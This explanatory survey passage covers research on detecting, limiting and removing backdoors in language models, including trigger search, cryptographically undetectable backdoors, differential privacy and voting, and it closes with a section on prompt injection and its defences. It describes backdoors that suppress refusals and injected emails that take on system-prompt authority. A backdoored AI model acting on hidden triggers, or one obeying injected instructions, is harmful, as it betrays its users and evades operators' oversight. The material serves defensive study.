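Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoored model's outputs reveal its poisoned training data. They trained a model to reply with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When the model wrote freely 512 times, one output was related to the planted behaviour, a question about the title of the fourth book.

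This was not a test of Microsoft's full scanner, which samples the model in many different ways and then analyses the results. Still, the trigger leaked far more often from Microsoft's models with the fixed payload, appearing on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. Haselhorst and colleagues used a smaller share of poisoned data, and their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no single phrase to memorise.

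Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean public one, called the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. A new prompt $x$ then gets the score

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{anchor}(x)-h_l^{suspect}(x)\right\|$$

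where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$. A high score means that the suspect does something with this prompt that the anchor never learned. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two activity vectors.

To find where the scores were high, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts was obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also scored high. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have guessed the trigger from these two groups. The same held for a model that favoured redistribution only when a federal employee asked about policy, where the groups about social policy and about government jobs both stood out.

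Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they expected a large collection of real prompts to include similar ones. Other collections might lack such prompts, either because they are smaller or by chance. The method also can't recover a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. In two models with triggers of this kind, requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the strings.

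The ranking also depends on the choice of anchor. It became much worse when the researchers audited two Qwen models with a Llama anchor, and for one backdoor, the top ten groups by direction score included no relevant ones. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each audit requires fine-tuning a new anchor.

A comparison with a clean model can also work without access to the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to find fine-tuned models that insert particular content whenever they do a certain task, such as writing verse. An auditor gives the fine-tuned model and its base model the same prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. For each of these, the auditor collects answers from both models and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's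 answers and in none of the base model's. Sun and colleagues tried this on 216 poisoned models and report few false positives on clean ones. Stronger poisoning was easier to detect. The auditor needs the exact base model, and the poisoned task has to be among the 141.

### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues used the backdoored models in ToxScreen, their July 2026 benchmark, to test what a defender can do without a clean model for comparison. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data and doesn't know the trigger or whether one exists. An outside auditor checking a downloaded model would be in roughly the same position. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and the benchmark covers four possible attacker goals: suppressing refusals, making answers negative, turning the model against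 one person, and making it classify harmful messages as safe.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers listed about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. For the refusal backdoor in OLMo-3-7B, for example, the trigger worked 87% of the time and ranked first.

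Putting the real trigger on the list makes this method look much better than it is. The experiment shows that a defender can often recognise the trigger after trying it, but a real defender has to find it first. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000, a random list of 24,000 tokens would include it about 19% of the time, so the defender would list it and rank it first in only about one case in ten. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about five times as much compute, which is practical. But a list of single tokens will never include a phrase of several words, and there are far too many possible phrases to search. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training, a position a real defender wouldn't know.

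Gradient search is meant to work without a list. It starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens that make the unwanted behaviour more likely, for up to 300 rounds. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which work even on models without a backdoor. This is unsurprising, since the search favours any string that produces the behaviour, and there are probably many more jailbreaks than triggers.

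Jailbreaks also made the ranked list less reliable. With the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random candidates turned the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first place was uninformative. In the Qwen3-4B refusal model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if almost any odd string can jailbreak it. A defender then has good reason not to use the model, even without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

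To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers developed a test based on curvature. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing (or towards whichever behaviour is under study). They calculate how $B$ responds to joint changes in the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

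Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is a prompt with the candidate $c$ added, and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. When the model refuses a request, its refusal depends heavily on particular weights, and $\sigma_1$ is large. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a trigger makes the model bypass those weights, so $\sigma_1$ drops and $\rho$ is low. Most jailbreaks left $\rho$ higher. Selecting only candidates with a low $\rho$ and an attack success rate of at least 30% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

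The curvature test is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The paper describes a cut-off of 0.70 for $\rho$ but reports results with 0.80. If the researchers chose the looser value after seeing where the triggers fell, the test may do worse on new models. Their chart also averages the triggers across attack types and shows one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. Curvature can only sort candidates, so the test can find a trigger only if the defender already has it among them.

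### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs, for example with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which probes predicted when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that when a triggered input was compared with a normal one, the triggered input got the higher score over 99% of the time. Some probes did this after training only on generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families.

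A probe works best for monitoring a model in use. It has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it can't find a backdoor in a stored model. The study of critical neurons also found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal activity resemble its response to a harmless one. A probe that looks for signs of a harmful request might therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

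Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models of 1 and 8 billion weights with harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so finding a feature that detects the trigger may not let a defender disable the backdoor. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some made the model change language without a trigger.

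The researchers in that study already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working out an unknown trigger from a model's internal activity, knowing only the payload. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the internal activity that would make the model produce the payload, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

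A defender might also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the refusal backdoors still worked about half as often as before. They also tried four other kinds of pruning. Deleting half of the other main layers (the MLP layers) cut the backdoors' success rate to about 7%. The most thorough method, deleting half of the individual weights across the whole model, cut it to about 2% but also lowered the MMLU score to about 30%, compared with 25% for random guessing. None of these methods would let a company prune an unknown model and then use it safely, especially since the backdoors that made answers negative survived even heavier pruning.

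### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a model-sharing site scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. The scanner catches 95% of the poisoned models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
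| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. In general,

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx0.087$$

The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, because nobody knows how many public models contain backdoors. At that rate, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 1,050 if at least half of its alarms were to be true. To show with 95% confidence that it was this accurate, its developers would have to test over 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's team tested 13, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-20 chance of raising no false alarms on that many.

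If a second scanner had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, running it on the 1,094 flagged models would leave about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones. In practice, the mistakes probably overlap, since a model that is easy to jailbreak could set off several kinds of detector.

A scanner is also more useful if it returns a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's does. An analyst can test the trigger on the model in minutes, which will rule out many false alarms. A method that returns only a score or a list of suspicious topics leaves the analyst much more work, and a site with a thousand flagged models may not have the staff to do it.

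In the example, a model that passes the scan has about a one-in-20,000 chance of being poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But this assumes that the scanner would catch 95% of real backdoors. Developers measure sensitivity on backdoors they planted themselves, mostly with short, fixed triggers and large amounts of poison. Attackers can also adapt to any detector they know about, so its sensitivity may fall once it is widely used.

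## What can be proved about detecting and limiting poison

A proof can cover every attacker of a certain type at once, which a scanner's test results cannot do. Cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can find certain backdoors, while other proofs put an upper limit on the damage poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it. These results depend heavily on what the attacker controls. The backdoors that are provably hard to find all come from someone who trains the model or writes its weights, and a person who posts web pages has much less control over the model.

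### A backdoor that checks a signature

A digital signature lets people check who wrote a message. The writer generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The writer uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Forging a signature without the signing key would take an infeasible amount of computation, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

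*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to make a trigger that outsiders can't guess. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and some minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and approves the loan, so the company can sell applicants the right digits.

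The bank can't discover the backdoor by testing. Any application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree must contain a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find such an application. The argument works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The backdoor may survive if the bank trains the classifier further. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves its weights exactly as they were. If the bank noticed that training hadn't changed the weights, it would have good reason to be suspicious.

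Inspecting the weights is more promising, because this construction doesn't hide the signature check. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that an inspector would easily discover the check. The inspector still couldn't produce a working trigger, because the verification key doesn't reveal the signing key.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

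To hide a backdoor in the weights themselves, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to much simpler networks. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. The network's answer is

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and the $w_i$ come from training. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a hidden regularity. For a secret key $s$, every $g_i\cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the answer too.

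The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and hand over everything, including the random numbers used. No efficient algorithm can tell the trainer's random numbers from honestly generated ones unless it can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A second version uses a hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. It relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, the task of telling whether a random network of connections contains a hidden small group whose members are all connected to each other.

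| Backdoored model | What the defender can see | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a signature check | Inputs and outputs | Reversing one-way functions |
| One hidden layer, cosine units | Weights and training data | Lattice problems |
| One hidden layer, ReLU units | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem |

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and post-quantum cryptography is based on lattice problems, so the lattice assumption still seems sound. The signature backdoor can use almost any signature scheme, so an attacker could replace a broken one.

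The white-box backdoors are of limited use to an attacker. The trigger is the same key added to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the classifier even more strongly.

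Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deeper networks that does give its owner a provable advantage. The network's first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The owner can use a key to alter any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. If the layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, the detector's advantage is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, or about 10% for hundredfold compression.

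Ordinary image classifiers have no such layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backdoor in them can be undetectable, but only when the backdoored classifier is compared with a copy of the original to which the researchers added noise, not with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues attacked similar classifiers and conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models using program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

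All of these attackers control the training or edit the finished model. A customer who specifies the training method could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed instructions. Producing that proof takes much more work than the training, and the approach doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to choose the method. An outsider who poisons web pages controls neither the training nor the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, and they cited the outlier method of Tran and colleagues as a reason.

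### Language models and triggers nobody can extract

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by compiling cryptographic functions directly into the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, a defender with full access to the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. The defender may still notice that part of the network looks strange, because the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability.

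If the cryptography holds, no gradient search can recover the trigger. Microsoft's scanner would probably fail too, since it depends on models repeating poisoned training examples, and this backdoor can be planted without them. But the attacker has to supply the weights, so the danger comes from downloaded models and dishonest developers.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A company doesn't always need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to notice when a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined this task as a game about models that answer yes or no:

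1. The attacker chooses a clean model $f$ and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ of the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

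A class of models is defendable if the defender has a strategy that almost always wins. The trigger must be random because, if two models differ on a single input, either could be the clean one, and an attacker who chose the trigger could make the defender see the same thing whichever model was clean.

The defender can win by training a new model on a small sample of ordinary inputs, labeled with the suspect model's answers, and running it on the input in question. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs will usually include none whose answer the backdoor changed. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes the majority answer. If that differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

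For this to work, the sample has to be small enough to avoid the backdoor but large enough to learn from. How much data learning requires depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of 0.1%. But $d$ grows with the number of weights. If it were 4 billion, a backdoor affecting one input in a billion would make $d\varepsilon$ equal to 4, and the theorem would promise nothing better than a coin toss.

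Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models, an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each input, and a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a given endpoint 30 tests deep. If the tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million reaches any endpoint that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs generally needs a deep endpoint, so the defender only has to check how many tests the input went through.

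If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can disguise the circuit so well that the trigger looks like any other input. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could still produce a network that is hard to understand in a less formal sense.

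### A rule that poisoning can install is a rule that others can learn

An attacker who can only supply labelled examples is much weaker, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let $V(x)=1$ if an input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples $S$ according to this rule, and training turns them into a model, $\text{Train}(S)$. Let $B$ be a check that returns 1 if the payload appears. Kaneko's lemma is that

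$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is a learned version of $V$.

In the proof, training receives no information about $V$ except the labels, and it produces a program that returns 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. A procedure that turns labelled examples into such a program is by definition a learning algorithm for $V$. The program is wrong only when the backdoor misses a trigger, at rate $\varepsilon_1$, or activates without one, at rate $\varepsilon_0$, so its overall error is at most the larger of the two rates.

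Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as rules based on a secret cryptographic key are meant to be. If it could, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could learn the rule by running the same training. The secret key doesn't change this, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker trained each model to output a fixed sentence when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. The defender trained the same base model, on equally many labelled examples, to say whether the rule held. In the easy version, the rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. In the hard version, each number had its own secret multiplier, and the rule depended on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three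 published backdoors for text. These are the results with 10,000 triggered examples, where 50% is chance:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. The rule isn't cryptographically secure with only 16 numbers, but ordinary training methods can't find it. The experiment shows what happens with the methods attackers actually use, but is weaker evidence about a defender who might try a specialised algorithm.

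The lemma assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. A firm whose assistant keeps mentioning ducks can collect summaries with and without ducks, but only after somebody has noticed the pattern. Kaneko expects examples to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident.

Kaneko also tried generating examples with Piccolo, an existing trigger-recovery method. The trigger in this test was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, Piccolo's examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The test also gave Piccolo the payload to aim for, which a defender checking an unfamiliar model usually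 wouldn't have.

The lemma doesn't cover some kinds of poison because it assumes that the attacker doesn't tailor the inputs to the secret rule. Bouaziz and colleagues did tailor their inputs, optimising gibberish texts to plant a secret that never appeared in the data. The lemma also doesn't directly cover documents that state the rule in words, which worked best for Hu and colleagues. But a defender who found such a document could read the rule in it.

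Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem helps a defender who already has triggered examples and wants to block every other trigger, including ones the attacker hasn't used yet. It doesn't show that poisoning leaves traces a scanner can find. It also doesn't contradict the undetectability results, because those concern attackers who control more than the labels.

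### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the influence of poison without looking for it. One approach is to split the training data into many separate groups, train a model on each and let the models vote. Christiano and colleagues trace this approach to work by Levine and Feizi in 2020. The developer can assign each document to a group by hashing its contents, so adding one document doesn't move the others.

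Suppose the leading answer is $g$ votes ahead of its closest rival. A poisoned document joins only one group, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the rival, which shrinks the gap by two. After $r$ poisoned documents, the gap is still at least $g-2r$, so the leader is certain to win if

$$r<\frac{g}{2}$$

For example, suppose 1,000 models vote on a loan, with 620 for approval, 300 for rejection and 80 for referring it to a person. Approval leads rejection by 320 votes. With 159 poisoned documents, approval still wins by at least 461 to 459, but 160 could produce a tie. Likewise, if the developer sees a gap of 320 after training, 159 or fewer poisoned documents can't have changed the result. To be sure of withstanding 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need a gap of more than 500, such as 751 votes to 249.

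This calculation assumes that one document can control a model's answer, which is very pessimistic. In the 250-document study, 100 documents weren't enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. If the same were true of each voting model, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in each of 160 groups, or over 16,000 in total. Voting may well protect against more poison than the proof guarantees.

Voting is impractical for a leading language model. If a developer divided 11 trillion tokens among 1,000 models, each would get 11 billion, slightly less than the 250-document study used to train a standard model with 600 million weights. The developer would replace one very capable model with 1,000 weak ones and have to run all of them for every answer. Dividing the data among fewer models would make each one better, but the vote could tolerate less poison.

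Written text also has no small set of answers for the models to vote on. They could vote on each token in turn, but the guarantee for a whole reply would be only as strong as the guarantee for its closest vote. If 400 models preferred "big" and 398 preferred "large", a single poisoned document could change that word and everything after it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training document can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect people whose personal data is in a dataset. In a typical method, the developer caps each document's effect on every training step and adds random noise. The definition compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one document. For every set $A$ of possible models,

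$$P(\text{Train}(D)\in A)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{Train}(D')\in A)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much influence one document can have, and smaller values give more protection. Let $A$ be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. One poisoned document can then multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

An attacker with $k$ documents can be handled by adding them one at a time. Each step multiplies the limit by another $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the total is

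$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\dots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ times}}=e^{k\varepsilon}$$

Suppose clean training would produce a certain bad behaviour with a probability of one in a million. With 250 poisoned documents, the guarantee becomes:

| $\varepsilon$ per document | Limit on the increase, $e^{250\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
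| 0.001 | 1.3 times | 1.3 in a million |
| 0.01 | 12 times | 12 in a million |
| 0.05 | 270,000 times | 27% |
| 0.1 | 70 billion times | No useful limit |
| 1 | About $4\times10^{108}$ times | No useful limit |

At $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee meaningfully limits the effect of a single document but gives no useful limit for 250. The proof therefore can't rule out a 250-document attack, though the noise might still disrupt the backdoor in practice.

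A developer could choose a much smaller $\varepsilon$, but the extra noise makes it harder for the model to learn from rare documents, including useful ones. Practical methods usually also allow a small probability of exceeding the limit, which grows with the number of poisoned documents. For a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the chance that clean training would produce it may be far below one in a million. That would make the guarantee stronger, but nobody can measure a probability that small by training models repeatedly. An attacker who expects differential privacy can also easily post more documents, for example as web comments. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, going from 250 to 2,500 poisoned documents raises the limit from 12 times the clean-training probability to about 70 billion times.

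### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without checking for germs first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user can pick a random number $u$ and have the program calculate

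$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

This takes three calls to the program, and all three are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs were faulty.

The same trick works for a backdoored model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answers on a particular input $x^*$ and all similar inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the correct answer at $x^*$. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the points so that each one, taken separately, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is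 accurate on most such inputs, so both answers are probably good. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

Averaging the model's answers on inputs close to $x^*$ is a weaker defence, although the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggested it. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker has to change an input. Otherwise, the attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

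The guarantees cover three classes of correct answers:

- **Linear functions.** The defender needs no new training data, and the number of questions to the model doesn't depend on the number of input variables, $n$. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about $n$. If the noise in the true data isn't malicious, a refined version reduces this to about $n^{0.9}$.
- **Polynomials of degree $d$.** The defender uses $d+1$ points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. With 1,000 variables and degree 2, that is 16 million, ignoring constants.
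- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are combinations of simple yes-or-no patterns in which every pattern that matters has a fairly large weight. They include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few variables. The defender uses the suspect model to find the important patterns, then measures their weights again on clean data and builds a new model from them.

In each case, the assumption is about the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, and the defender can check that with a few random samples. The approach therefore works even against cryptographically undetectable backdoors.

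A language model's task has no known pattern of this kind. A good summary of an email, for example, isn't a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree of the email's words, and many summaries are equally good. To use the method, a defender would need a way to work out a good summary of one email from the model's summaries of other, random emails, and nobody has found a way to do that.

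## Why prompt injection is hard to detect

An injected instruction is part of the input, so software can examine it before the model acts. But it is hard to tell apart from everything else the assistant reads.

### One sequence of tokens

The software around the office assistant joins the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and an email into one prompt, and adds marker tokens to show the role of each part. But at every layer, the network can process each token using information from all the tokens before it, whichever part they came from.

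A model learns from examples in post-training to treat text after a "system" marker as an order and text after a "tool result" marker as information. Nothing in the network's design enforces this distinction, and the model learns other clues at the same time. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, cites evidence that models may infer who is speaking from the form of a text, whatever its true source. An email written in the style of a system prompt can therefore gain some of a system prompt's authority. Attackers have also imitated the markers to make part of a web page look like a message from the user.

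*When Context Gets Root* describes attacks in which the software around the model rebuilds the prompt and puts the attacker's text in a more trusted position. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would then follow the attacker's instructions, because they arrive with a trusted label.

### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, which many programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does and perhaps download the whole customer list. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, called SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately. The database has already fixed what the command does, so it only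 compares the visitor's text with the names on file.

David C argued in a December 2025 post that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A language model only predicts the next token, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. A security team that expects a complete fix might buy a product marketed as one and then give its AI assistant too much access.

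A database can compare names without interpreting them, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, so the email's meaning has to influence the output. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be open to some trick.

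His argument is convincing about guarantees but leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. Predicting the next token doesn't stop a model from learning to use reliable labels. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes one way to supply them, which is to add a vector for the source to each token's usual vector:

$$x_i = e(t_i) + s(r_i)$$

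Here $e(t_i)$ represents the token and $s(r_i)$ its privilege level. An outsider can't forge $s(r_i)$, because the software assigns it. But the model still has to learn how to use the label, and the paper suggests that a label added only at the input may lose its effect in later layers.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injections hidden in the material the agent reads. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of trials.

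Other defences change the model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used automatically generated examples of conflicting instructions to train OpenAI models to follow the operator over the user, and both over third parties such as web pages. They reported a drastic gain in robustness, even against types of attack that were not in the training data, with little loss of ability. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out, so a firm that rents a model depends on the developer's version of the hierarchy.

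*StruQ* (2024) follows the idea of parameterised queries as closely as a language model allows. Before the input reaches the model, a program puts the prompt and the data in separate, marked sections and deletes any marker tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The developer trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt section. StruQ brought the success rate of hand-written attacks close to zero, but attacks that a computer had optimised against the model still often worked.

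*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the markers and the filter but trains on pairs of answers. Each training prompt $x$ contains an injection. The preferred answer $y_w$ does what the user asked, and the rejected answer $y_l$ does what the injection asked. Training minimises the standard loss for preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

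where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad one less likely, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Optimised attacks had broken two undefended models in 89% and 97% of trials. SecAlign cut their success to less than a quarter of StruQ's rate.

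Both methods may make models somewhat less useful. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) confirmed that the defended models' answers were about as good as an undefended model's in direct comparisons, but found some loss of usefulness in other tests. It also found that StruQ's protection was uneven. Attack scores for one StruQ model ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, depending on the attack and the benchmark.

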